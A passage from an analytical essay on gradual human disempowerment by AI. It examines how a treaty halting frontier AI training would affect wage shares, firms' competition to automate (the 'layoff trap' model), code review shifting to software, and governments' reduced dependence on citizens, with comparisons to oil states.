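Jones and Tonetti also calculated what would have happened if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. They found that 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain) between 1950 and 2023 would not have occurred. Improving machines at a fixed list of tasks soon adds little to output, because the tasks they can't do hold it back. Likewise, if a treaty froze the list of tasks AI could do, improvements within the list might change rather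 little.

The 87% figure warrants some caution because the paper is marked as preliminary and its record of which tasks firms automated comes from queries to ChatGPT's Deep Research, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". The share of growth attributed to automation also depends on whether it includes later improvements to machines already in place. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk the two gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

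The comparison also makes a treaty look more effective than it would be, because the experiment freezes the set of tasks that firms have automated, while a frontier limit would freeze the set of tasks that AI can do. The second set could be much larger. Firms may need many years to automate everything existing models can do, and under the formula, people's share would keep falling throughout that time even if no model improved.

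### What the wage share leaves out

The formula takes r/w as given, but a halt could easily change it. Displaced accountants would look for work in tasks that AI cannot do, which would push down wages there. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats the speed of this shift as a central uncertainty, because the faster workers move into the remaining tasks, the less those tasks hold back output. If wages fell until AI cost a tenth of the wage instead of a hundredth, the human share at b = 0.8 and s = 0.5 would fall from 71% to 44%. Workers would lose a large part of their income without any new model or further automation.

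New kinds of work would counteract this replacement. In the simulations of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share dips as AI spreads, then settles at about 40% if no new human tasks appear and about 60% if new tasks balance the automated ones. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts, but they suggest that a halt might help by giving people time to invent new occupations.

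The biggest omission is whether people make the decisions, which a high wage share does not show. At a delivery company, software might choose the routes, set the prices, hire the drivers and rank their performance. The drivers' wages might make up 71% of the company's costs even though the drivers have no say in anything it does. The formula gives the same answer for a company whose managers decide everything and use AI only for arithmetic.

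Narayanan expects knowledge workers to become managers of AI. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. Writing the code was perhaps a third of the work before AI, and it is the only part that AI is shortening. He compares future knowledge workers to crane operators, who control the machine that does the lifting.

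Jones and Tonetti assume, following Moravec's paradox, that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Evolution refined walking and dexterity over millions of years but did not prepare people for chess. If AI stopped improving while this pattern still held, people might keep the care work, repairs and lifting while AI did much of the analysis on which decisions depend.

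The drivers would still have some power, because if nothing moves without them, they can stop everything. That ability is part of what implicit alignment means. A halt that kept s low and b below 90% would therefore preserve people's ability to obstruct an institution. It would do less to preserve their part in running it, because real authority (effective control over what an organisation does) could pass to software with no change in the payroll.

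### How permitted models keep improving

In practice, the ceiling b would keep rising under a training ban instead of staying fixed, as assumed so far, and some of the increase would be legal.

The least restricted route is better software around the models. Coding agents, for example, made an existing ability useful to programmers by giving a model access to files and letting it run and correct its own code. Narayanan places products second of four stages, after the models themselves and before early adoption and adaptation, when organisations rearrange themselves around the technology. He thinks adaptation takes decades and has hardly started, even in software. When factory owners first got electricity, they used it in place of the steam engine and changed nothing else, which didn't work. It took about 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever it was needed, which allowed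 them to lay the factory out around the assembly line.

AI as Normal Technology treats this slowness as reassuring, and there is evidence for that view. Machine translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. The number of radiologists has grown since a famous prediction that AI would soon replace them. When a service becomes cheaper, people often want more of it. But slow adaptation also has a drawback for a treaty, because if it takes decades to reorganise work around existing models, most of the delegation they make possible would happen after the halt had begun.

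Deployers could also spend more computation on each answer, as Ansari warned. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimates that ten times more inference often improves results as much as three to ten times more pre-training, the main stage of training. As a rule of thumb, he counts each factor of ten in inference as 0.7 of a factor of ten in training. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's proposed limit, and run with 10,000 times the usual computation would perform like a model trained with about 10^27 FLOP, without any new training.

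The rule overstates the gains from extra inference. Many techniques stop benefiting from more computation at some point, and engineers need time to find a way past that limit, although Ord notes that they were doing so quickly when he wrote. The gains also vary by task. Extra inference helps most with problems whose solutions can be checked, such as mathematics and programming, and with work that takes a person a long time and calls for methodical thought. It would probably improve AI's performance more at tax advice than at mediation.

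Cost also limits how far running existing models for longer could replace people. Running a model for a hundred times longer can cost up to a hundred times as much. If AI started at 1% of the cost of a person (r/w = 0.01), that would make it as expensive as the person it replaced. Ord thinks the first AI systems to match people at a given job might cost more than people do, at least for a while. A firm would therefore reserve heavy inference for a few valuable problems, and AI might do cheap routine work no better than the original model does.

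If nothing else changes, cheaper AI raises the human share when s is below 1, because AI's part of the bill shrinks. At s = 0.5 and b = 0.8, a further tenfold fall in the price of AI takes the share from 71% to 89%. But the firm can spend the saving on ten times more inference, which by Ord's rule is equivalent to about five times more training compute. Tasks that AI could do only at too high a price then become worth giving to it, which raises b and lowers the human share. The optional cap on chip production in MIRI's draft would slow this down.

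### Better methods on the same chips

Treaty drafters worry most about improvements that come from research. MIRI's drafters assume that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. That is the lowest estimate reported in *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a survey of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The highest is 60-fold. At that rate, in less than 14 months a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match what 10^26 FLOP achieves now, compared with about four years at the threefold rate.

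Barnett agrees with MIRI's drafters that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need restrictions on research too, but he thinks these would be hard to enforce. Researchers could move to a country that refuses to monitor them, and states that won't let inspectors into military datacentres may also keep them out of classified research programmes. If AI systems learned to do AI research themselves, rules for human researchers would be much less effective, and governments would need the controls on inference that the drafters hoped to avoid.

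Even if restrictions succeeded, firms could still make progress using the data that existing systems generate as people use them. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which data makes machines more productive. In the model, capital receives all of the income in the long run, even when tasks complement one another. The Baumol effect protects workers in such models because spending shifts towards whatever machines have not made cheap, but here the range of automated tasks grows fast enough to overwhelm it. A low s therefore protects workers well only while b stays fixed. MIRI's draft allows small-scale retraining on a company's own records, so b would still rise a little.

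A halt to frontier training would limit AI's ability to replace people more in some kinds of work than in others. The limit would be strongest where AI lacks something that only new training methods could supply, which may be true of learning on the job. It would be weakest in desk work with checkable results, where better software, longer inference and modest retraining all help. Much of the record-keeping and rule-applying that governments and companies do is work of this kind.

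### A slower pace, and the end of a halt

Barnett points out that slowing or steering AI development would require largely the same system of declared chips, monitored datacentres and mutual inspection as stopping it. Governments might still agree on a slower pace instead of a halt, because it sounds less demanding. In the task model, slowing down would also achieve less than stopping. If b rose from 0.8 by two percentage points a year, it would reach 0.99 in nine and a half years. At half that speed it would take nineteen years, and at s = 0.5 people would still end up with 9% of spending. Most of the loss would also come late. People would lose almost as much of their share over the four points between 0.95 and 0.99 as over the first eighty.

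A slowdown would give people time, which they might use to develop new occupations, write laws and learn which decisions they regret handing over to AI. But they might also prepare less, through what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". Students and employers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement harder to avoid. A slowdown with a published schedule for raising the cap could make this worse, because everyone could see which skills were next. A halt with no end date would at least give students a reason to train.

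There might be plenty of time even without a treaty. Jones and Tonetti simulate a future with no treaty, in which AI helps to produce new ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links are gone. If these simulations are right, a slowdown would seem less urgent. But they depend on the same low value of s as the rest of the paper, and wage shares could fall long before growth took off.

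The weak links are also a reason to end a halt. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only once people have automated the vast majority of these links. A treaty that stopped AI when it could do 80% of tasks would keep people in work but give up the largest economic gains, and voters and finance ministers would probably notice the loss.

MIRI's drafters think the halt might have to last for decades. AI could advance quickly once it ended, because the draft lets members keep their chips. The drafters discuss this as a danger of cheating, because a country that broke the agreement might be able to build a superintelligence soon afterwards, whereas rebuilding a dismantled industry could take a decade or more. An authorised restart could use the same chips. By then, firms and ministries would also have spent years reorganising their work around AI, which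 is the slow part in Narayanan's account, and they could use a stronger model within the arrangements they already had. In the task model, the fall from 71% to 9% might then take a few years, even if it would have taken decades without the halt.

People may also be unable to take back the tasks they had handed over in the meantime. Jones and Tonetti assume that a task never returns to people once machines have taken it, partly to simplify the mathematics, though they also find this plausible over ten years or longer. Barnett lists society's growing dependence on AI among the developments that would make restraint politically harder, and rates it as difficult to reverse. He would prefer a treaty that allows inference, because countries would give up less by holding back. But dependence could then keep growing while the treaty lasted, so a government that lifted the halt and regretted it could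 find a second one harder to impose than the first.

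## Competition between firms to replace people with AI

How much firms used existing models during a halt would depend on what they gained and on what happened to them if they held back while rivals went ahead. Kulveit and colleagues list four incentives for firms to delegate to AI, and a frontier limit would affect each differently.

### Four incentives to delegate

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make better and faster decisions than managers about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, so a company that insists on close human supervision would lose business to one that doesn't. This pressure matters for disempowerment because it affects management as well as routine work. A limit on frontier AI would slow the improvement in AI's decisions, but a company could still lose business to rivals that made better use of existing models.

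AI is also easier to scale than people are. An accountant needs years of training, but a firm can copy a model that does accounts for the cost of the computing, run it day and night, and use it in every country where the firm trades. Kulveit and colleagues think this draws investors towards businesses that can grow without hiring. A limit on AI training would not change this, although the optional cap on chip production in MIRI's draft could make each extra copy more expensive.

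Regulation also encourages firms to replace people with AI. Employers must meet minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions, and the state taxes wages. AI carries few equivalent costs, so a firm may replace an employee with software that would not be worth buying if both faced the same rules. A limit on frontier AI would not remove this difference, but it might help indirectly by giving legislators more time to catch up, since part of the problem is that AI changes faster than the law.

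Finally, firms can spend on AI what they would have spent on training staff (anticipatory disinvestment). A halt would probably weaken this incentive more than the others, because it depends on firms expecting better models.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a model of competition between firms to examine whether firms that saw the danger could agree to stop. A list of incentives doesn't show this, or how strong the incentives are.

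### The layoff trap

The players are N identical firms that sell the same product. Each starts with L tasks, and a worker does each task for a wage w. AI can do a task for a lower cost c, so a firm saves s = w − c whenever it replaces a worker. Each firm chooses once, at the same time as the others, what share α of its tasks to automate. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so the cost of integrating the next task rises with α and equals k × α.

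The workers are also customers who spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's product. A laid-off worker recovers a fraction η of the lost wage w through a new job or benefits, so each layoff costs the industry ℓ = λ(1 − η)w in sales. Because all N firms sell at the same market price, they share the lost sales equally, and the firm that made the layoff bears only ℓ/N. Economists call this a demand externality because most of the cost falls on other firms.

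A firm's profit is then

profit = Π₀ + L × [α(s − ℓ/N) − kα²/2 − (ℓ/N) × (sum of the rivals' shares)]

where Π₀ is what the firm earns if nobody automates. The rivals' choices appear only in the last term, which the firm cannot influence. Its best choice is therefore the same whatever they do:

α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

Game theorists call this a dominant strategy. If the firms could choose together, they would account for all the lost sales and choose a lower α, (s − ℓ)/k. The difference, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, grows with the number of firms. A monopolist would bear all the lost sales itself, so it would not automate too much.

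Suppose there are seven firms, each with 1,000 workers on $50,000 a year, and AI can do a worker's job for $15,000, saving the firm $35,000. A laid-off worker recovers 30% of the lost wage, and would have spent half of the remaining $35,000 on the industry's product. Each layoff therefore costs the industry $17,500 in sales, of which the firm responsible loses $2,500. Suppose also that integrating AI into the next task costs $50,000 × α, where α is the share of tasks already automated. A firm acting alone automates until this cost reaches $32,500, its saving minus its own lost sales, which happens at 65% of tasks. Seven firms acting together would count the full $17,500 in lost sales and stop at 35%.

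These dollar amounts keep the proportions that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use to illustrate the losses. The model then gives the following change in one firm's yearly profit, compared with a world where nobody automates.

| | Six rivals automate 35% | Six rivals automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Firm automates 35% | +$3.06 million | −$1.44 million |
| Firm automates 65% | +$5.31 million | +$0.81 million |

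In both columns the firm earns $2.25 million more by choosing 65%. All seven firms therefore choose 65%, and each earns $0.81 million instead of the $3.06 million it would have earned if all had chosen 35%. Workers' total income falls by 45.5% instead of 24.5%.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that everyone knows from the start exactly how layoffs reduce sales, so warning firms about the consequences would change nothing.

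### Why the firms can't agree to stop

A promise among the firms to stop at 35% would not hold. The table shows that a firm would gain $2.25 million by breaking the promise while the others kept it.

A partial agreement helps somewhat, but the firms that stay out gain more than those that sign. Suppose four of the seven sign and choose what is best for the four together. They count $10,000 of lost sales for each layoff, so they automate 50%, while the other three stay at 65%. Each member then gains about $1.4 million and each outsider about $2.3 million. Only an agreement that included all seven would lower automation to 35%.

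Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give further reasons why such an agreement is unlikely to form. The loss each firm causes is spread over many others, so no single rival has much reason to negotiate over it. Firms can't easily observe how much of their rivals' internal work is automated. Automation is also expensive to undo, so retaliating against a firm that cheats doesn't restore the old position. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task would bring automation to the level firms would choose together.

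Some of these obstacles resemble those governments face with a treaty on AI use. A government can inspect a firm in ways that a competitor can't, but it would still have to find out how much of the firm's work AI was doing, and the work might move abroad if only one country taxed automation.

### How much to trust the model

Two other economic forces weaken the trap without removing it. If layoffs push wages down, replacing workers saves less, so firms automate more slowly. But this fully corrects the problem only when wages have fallen almost to the price of AI, which would leave workers badly off. If owners spend some of their profits on the industry's product, they make up for part of the lost sales. New jobs could reverse the result. If laid-off workers found better-paid work, so that η rose above 1, each layoff would increase sales and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and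 Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because workers displaced in the past have usually suffered large and lasting losses of income.

A weaker point is the unrealistic assumption that workers spend half of their income on the product of a single industry. If the figure were 5%, the seven firms would automate 69.5% of tasks when acting alone and 66.5% when acting together, so the trap would nearly vanish. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that the single industry understates the problem, since layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. That is plausible, but it also means the lost sales would be spread over thousands of firms in unrelated trades, so an agreement within one industry would achieve very little.

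The 5% case also shows that most of the automation doesn't come from the trap. Firms replace people mainly because AI is cheaper, and they would replace two thirds of them even if they cooperated perfectly. The trap is the extra automation that competition causes beyond the point that suits the firms. The model doesn't measure how much influence people lose, since a task in it could be packing boxes or choosing the company's suppliers.

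### What a training limit would freeze

In the basic model, a machine and a person produce the same amount per task. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then let AI produce φ times as much, so that φ = 1.1 means 10% more. A firm that automates more than its rivals now also produces more and wins a larger share of the market. Every firm tries this, so the gains in market share cancel out, but the extra automation remains. Buyers still spend the same total amount, so the level of automation that would be best for the firms as a group does not change.

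With the numbers above, and with spending from outside the industry at about 1.4 times its wage bill, φ = 1.1 raises the share of tasks that each firm automates from 65% to 78%. The share is 93% at φ = 1.25 and reaches 100% at about φ = 1.35. The cooperative level is 35% throughout. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that a higher φ also lowers prices, so people can buy more with what they have left, and that the model's measure of losses ignores this.

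A training limit would mainly freeze φ. In this example, it would keep automation near 65%, when it would otherwise have risen to 78% or 93%. This benefit comes from stopping the part of the race that better AI causes. But the limit would not change ℓ/N. Each firm would still bear only a seventh of the sales losses it caused, so it would still automate 30 percentage points more than the firms would choose together.

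A limit also wouldn't stop the costs of AI and of integrating it from falling. AI could get cheaper as chips moved from training to inference. If it cost $5,000 per job instead of $15,000, each firm would automate 85% instead of 65%. Integration would also get easier as firms learned how to reorganise around the models they had. If the cost of fitting in each further task fell by a fifth, each firm would automate 81% even with AI still at $15,000 per job.

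A limit could do better than this if it came early. The model assumes that AI can do any task once a firm has paid the cost of integration. Suppose instead that the capability ceiling allowed AI to do only half of the tasks. All seven firms would then automate 50%, and each would gain $2.5 million instead of $0.81 million. The treaty would impose a restraint that the firms could not enforce on one another. It would not need inspectors in every office, because no model capable of more would exist for firms to use. However, a ceiling above 65% would have no effect. The benefit would depend on how much of the work existing models can already do, and on whether the treaty arrives before firms have found that out.

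### What firms have done so far

If the race described in the model were well under way, it would be visible in company accounts. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for mass layoffs together with falling profits, since cheaper technology normally raises profits. They don't claim that this has happened, and say they have found a vulnerability, not a crisis. Their examples of layoffs come from company announcements. In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Such an announcement isn't strong evidence that AI has taken over the work, because it only shows how a chief executive wants to explain job cuts.

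*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Among firms with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue, the share using AI agents beyond the pilot stage rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Among smaller firms it stayed at 22%. The survey defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own, so these figures are a closer measure of delegation than figures on chatbot use would be. But they don't show who approves what the agents do, and they rely on people, many of them senior executives, describing their own organisations.

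The financial effects are much smaller. The share of respondents who attributed any of their operating profit to AI was 37%, the same as the year before. Only 14% said that AI had helped to reduce their organisation's workforce over the past year, although 32% had expected this in the previous survey. For the coming year, 39% expect reductions. Flat profits would fit a race in which firms compete away their savings from AI. But with so few reductions reported, they fit equally well with AI not yet being much use to most firms. One in five respondents said that the running costs of AI had limited their use of it.

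The difference between large and small firms doesn't fit the layoff trap very well. The model predicts excessive automation to be worst in industries with many competitors, and large firms presumably face fewer. Large firms may find integration cheaper because they have more engineers and more repeated work to spread the cost over. If so, integration costs matter more now than the number of rivals, and small firms may follow later as the software gets easier to install.

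The US Census Bureau asks a wider range of firms whether they use AI. The share saying yes rose steadily from 18% to 22% over eight months on an unchanged question, according to figures discussed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and by Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment* (both 2026). The survey measures only whether firms use AI, so a shop whose owner asks a chatbot to improve an advertisement counts the same as a company that lets AI set its prices.

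### One company's order to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a decision as it moves from people to software, which surveys cannot do. It uses records that one company, which sells software to businesses, let the researchers examine. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before they are added.

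The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, and used coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months to account for other influences. Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, so the company met its target. He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase, about 46%, to AI, and they are unsure of its exact size because developers chose when to adopt the tools. The company also placed no limits on spending, so an ordinary firm would probably gain less.

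By the end, AI had written about 90% of the company's pull requests. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and software reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Reviewers had twice as much to check as before, and much of the remaining human review was approval without comment.

This is much better evidence of delegation than the surveys, because the company's engineers used to judge whether a change was good enough. The official target covered only the number of changes. Review moved to software because people could not keep up with the code that other software was writing. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, so the engineers had little reason to object. However, He and colleagues warn that this measure misses security problems and code that will be hard to maintain.

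Other software companies have deliberately gone further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes StrongDM's instruction to its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Some engineers see human review as a bottleneck that cancels out the gains from AI, while others think people must remain accountable at every step. The first group's argument reflects the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, though it comes from an industry that is unusually quick to adopt AI and can test much of its work automatically.

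He and colleagues found that a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use, doubling after about nine months. If the later gain comes from experience, it would continue during a halt in frontier development. But several new models came out in the same period, and the share of code written by AI rose fastest after one of them, Anthropic's Opus 4.5. The researchers tried to separate the effect of experience from that of new models and could not. When they tested an invented release date, in a month without a new model, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

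### More code and fewer beginners

Greater output from individual engineers doesn't necessarily mean greater output from the industry. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Some step between writing code and releasing the product still limits the pace, consistent with the weak-links view of the economy. The figures show heavy use of a tool but provide little evidence about who decides what to release. If anything, they suggest that people still do.

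The evidence on jobs is strongest for young workers. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University updated a 2025 study known as "Canaries", which used the records of a large payroll company. The update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. It doesn't find the same thing across the whole workforce.

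Sceptics point out that interest rates also rose steeply from 2022, and that technology companies started to cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Both would reduce the hiring of beginners. Much of the over-hiring was in software, which is also among the occupations most exposed to AI, so comparing more and less exposed jobs can't fully separate these effects from AI's.

If AI is responsible, the gap looks more like the disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe than like delegated decisions. Beginners rarely decide much, but firms that don't hire them will have fewer experienced people later. A halt would not by itself restore those jobs, because existing models can already handle the tasks that beginners used to do.

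The evidence shows that firms are adopting AI quickly and that some have let it make real judgements in software. There is much less sign of this outside software. Nothing so far shows that firms are automating more than is in their collective interest.

### If the owners stay in charge

The main objection to the economic part of the argument is that people would still own the firms even if firms replaced most of their staff. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published online, develops this objection at length. Wages may disappear, but the income would then go to the owners of capital. AI systems could invest on their behalf, as fund managers do now. If AI systems earned wages of their own, competition would push those wages down to the cost of computing, because AI systems are easy to copy, and governments could tax whatever remained.

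The notes also question whether competition takes power away from owners. An owner can tell AI to make as much money as possible, leave it alone, and collect the profits. Competition rewards him for giving up supervision but not for giving up ownership. The writer therefore guesses that a world in which everybody loses power even though AI obeys is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that disobeys.

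In one reply in the comments under the notes, Kulveit and colleagues argued that shareholders could keep the formal authority to decide after real authority had moved elsewhere. They compared this to the British monarchy. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects taxes in the King's name, as its predecessors did in the thirteenth century. The king then had considerable say over taxes and could spend the money, but today he has neither power. Another commenter fairly objected that kings did not lose their power through gradual drift alone. Parliament executed Charles I and replaced James II, and later kings gave way with those examples in mind. The objection suggests that owners would notice an attempt to take their power away, though they might not notice if they merely stopped using it.

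The other replies are about people who own little. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them. The writer of the notes asked why this would matter more than it does now, and one of the co-authors answered that someone who loses his savings today can still work. A pensioner who loses her pension may not be able to, and if everyone lived on investments, everyone would be in her position. The same co-author noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in the leading AI companies. Defenders of the objection pointed out that such rules would hold back AI systems at least as much as people. That addresses the worry that AI will outgrow its owners, but not the worry about people who own no share of it.

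Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument also imagine a contest between two companies. One tells its AI to make the company as powerful as possible. The other gives the same instruction but adds that its managers must stay in charge. If the added condition puts the second company at any disadvantage, the first wins, and it wins without managers in charge. Critics reply that the disadvantage could be small, because an obedient AI could compete just as hard while leaving its owners the final say over what to do with the proceeds. The software company's experience suggests that the size of the disadvantage depends on what being in charge involves. Having engineers read each change was enough of a burden that the company reviewed less, but letting the owners keep the profits was no disadvantage.

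The layoff trap complicates the objection in a different way. In that model, AI is perfectly obedient, and the owners make every decision and receive all the profits. They still end up with 65% automation when all of them would prefer 35%, because obedient AI gives each owner control only over his own firm, not the industry. The answer given in the notes is that only a few governments and AI companies would need to cooperate, and that governments can regulate everyone else. This may be right for developing AI, but it is less convincing for using it, which involves millions of small firms.

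The argument in the notes relies on owners having honest and extremely capable AI advisers, who would warn them if they were about to lose control and help them coordinate. A frontier limit would prevent those advisers from being built. Firms would still have AI that was good enough to take over much of their routine work, but it would be much less able to tell them where the process was leading. On the other hand, a limit set low enough would preserve workers' power to strike, which matters most to people who own no shares. A higher limit would do little for them, because it would not change who owns the firms.

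## Competition between states and delegation inside governments

Owners and workers both need a state that will enforce their claims, so it matters why governments look after people. Elections are part of the reason, but governments without real elections also build schools and hospitals. Kulveit and colleagues think these governments do so largely because they need people to work, pay taxes and obey.

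### Why governments need people

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because their rulers relied on the population for money and soldiers. A state that wanted to compete with its neighbours needed educated workers and an army with some reason to fight, so it extended schooling and political rights. Something similar can happen under an autocracy. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law before they were democracies, and Kulveit and colleagues count this among the causes of their transition to democracy about two generations later.

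Taxes give a government a stake in its people's earnings. Skilled and healthy workers pay more tax than poor ones, and the government relies on most of them paying voluntarily, because no tax office could pursue everybody. If AI produced most of the output, the government could collect its revenue from a few companies instead. It would then gain less from educating people and lose less if they stopped cooperating.

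Soldiers and police restrain a government because it can't treat their families too badly and because they can refuse orders. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German security forces stood aside while about 70,000 people marched, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. AI surveillance lets a smaller force watch more people, and armed drones let a government fight with a smaller army. If software can also predict where a protest will form, police can break it up early, and fewer officers will have to decide whether to shoot.

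Officials have some discretion in how they apply the law. A clerk can overlook a late form, leak a document or drag out an instruction he thinks illegal. A government may see this as a reason to replace him with AI. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, as long as they stay under control, don't take bribes, build up a power base or object on grounds of conscience.

A halt in training would protect these ties unevenly. If people kept most of the income, governments would still need their taxes. Existing AI can watch camera footage and suggest targets, but it can't patrol a street, so police and soldiers would keep much of their power to refuse. Officials would be the most exposed to replacement because they mostly do desk work, where existing models are strongest. They are also often the first to learn that a government is planning something illegal.

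Rulers who replaced people with AI might also make themselves less secure. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that authoritarian states control people mainly by threatening punishment and appealing to loyalty and honour, and neither works on software. Hackers could turn the software against its owners, and the state would also have more unemployed citizens with a grievance. These risks might well deter a cautious dictator from handing his security forces to autonomous agents. They are smaller with today's models, which people mostly use as tools, and angry citizens endanger the regime only if the police can't contain them.

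### What oil states show

A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would resemble a rentier state, and several writers use oil states to predict how it would behave. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government uses its oil money to keep elites and the army loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, makes the same comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have spent heavily on public jobs, subsidies and health care. Citizens there live fairly comfortably but have little say in government, which is closer to relative disempowerment.

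Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes states less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. He suggested this was because oil lets governments keep taxes low and hand out benefits, lets them spend more on internal security, and slows people's move into the industrial and office jobs that help citizens elsewhere to organise. AI could have all of these effects, and it might also take such jobs away from people who already have them.

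Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). A country may have been autocratic long before anyone found oil there, so comparing it with a democracy without oil proves little. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, some of them back to the nineteenth century, and found that growing oil income did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries, but governments then took over the industry. Andersen and Ross used Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil hindered democracy after that change.

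If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect depends on who collects the money. Most countries would buy their AI from American or Chinese companies, so their governments might lose income tax without gaining anything like oil revenue. That would leave them poorer but no less dependent on their citizens. The comparison with oil states fits the United States and China best, since the profits would arise there. But the evidence from oil is mainly about autocracies that last longer than they otherwise would. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. So the research gives some support to the claim that easy revenue helps rulers resist demands for a say in government, but much less to the claim that it would undo an established democracy.

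The comparison with oil states covers a government's need for taxes but not its need for soldiers, police and officials, because oil revenue doesn't do their work. If AI made governments less dependent on their citizens for both taxes and labor, the effect could be larger than anything in the oil data.

### Whether competition leaves governments a choice

A government might decide to keep people in its offices and army anyway, but whether it could sustain that choice depends on its rivals. MacInnes and colleagues (2024) argue in *Anarchy as Architect* that competition between states selects for effective forms of rule, whether or not they are good for the people under them. No world government protects states from their rivals, so less effectively organised states lose power or copy those that do better. Technology changes which forms of rule are effective.

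In *Institutional selection in international relations*, Spruyt (1994) had earlier used a similar argument to explain why Europe came to consist of sovereign territorial states, although leagues of trading towns and city-states had once been serious competitors. Territorial states standardised weights and measures and made their economies more productive, which gave them more to spend on war. Their success did not depend on their subjects being happier.

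On this view, the schools and voting rights that Tilly explained were a lucky accident. In an age of factories and mass armies, the states that won were those that got the most out of large numbers of people, which often meant treating them better. If the strongest states of the future are those that get the most out of AI, treating people well will no longer give states an advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how a government might become unable to remove AI from its military systems without leaving its armed forces outmatched.

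The strength of competitive pressure on states is less certain than this suggests. Conquest has been rare since 1945, and badly run states usually survive. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (2016) finds that, among states with strong allies in this period, democracies responded to military pressure by lowering taxes at first and moving spending towards social programmes. They later raised taxes on the basis of a new bargain with their citizens. Autocracies took as much as they could at once and failed to build lasting tax systems. Since the response depended on the kind of government already in place, a democracy with allies may have room to keep people in its institutions even if that makes them less efficient.

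Kulveit and colleagues also list two incentives to use AI that governments would have even without foreign rivals. AI makes administration cheaper and faster, and it gives rulers tighter control over their own staff.

### Who decides in the governments that delegate

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, observe that public agencies increasingly use AI to write, interpret and carry out policy, while the law on delegation, giving reasons and judicial review still assumes that a human official made the decision. The best-known cases of 2025 and 2026 differ in how far agencies have gone in using AI this way.

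In April 2025, the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to help draft laws and suggest changes to existing ones, drawing on court rulings and data about the laws' effects. The government expected this to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. The Emirates, which has long depended on oil, is among the first countries to need fewer people to write its laws. The cabinet and the country's rulers still decide what becomes law, but legal drafters lose influence, as do the officials who used to notice that a law needed changing. The parliament is advisory and only half elected, so voters already had little influence over legislation.

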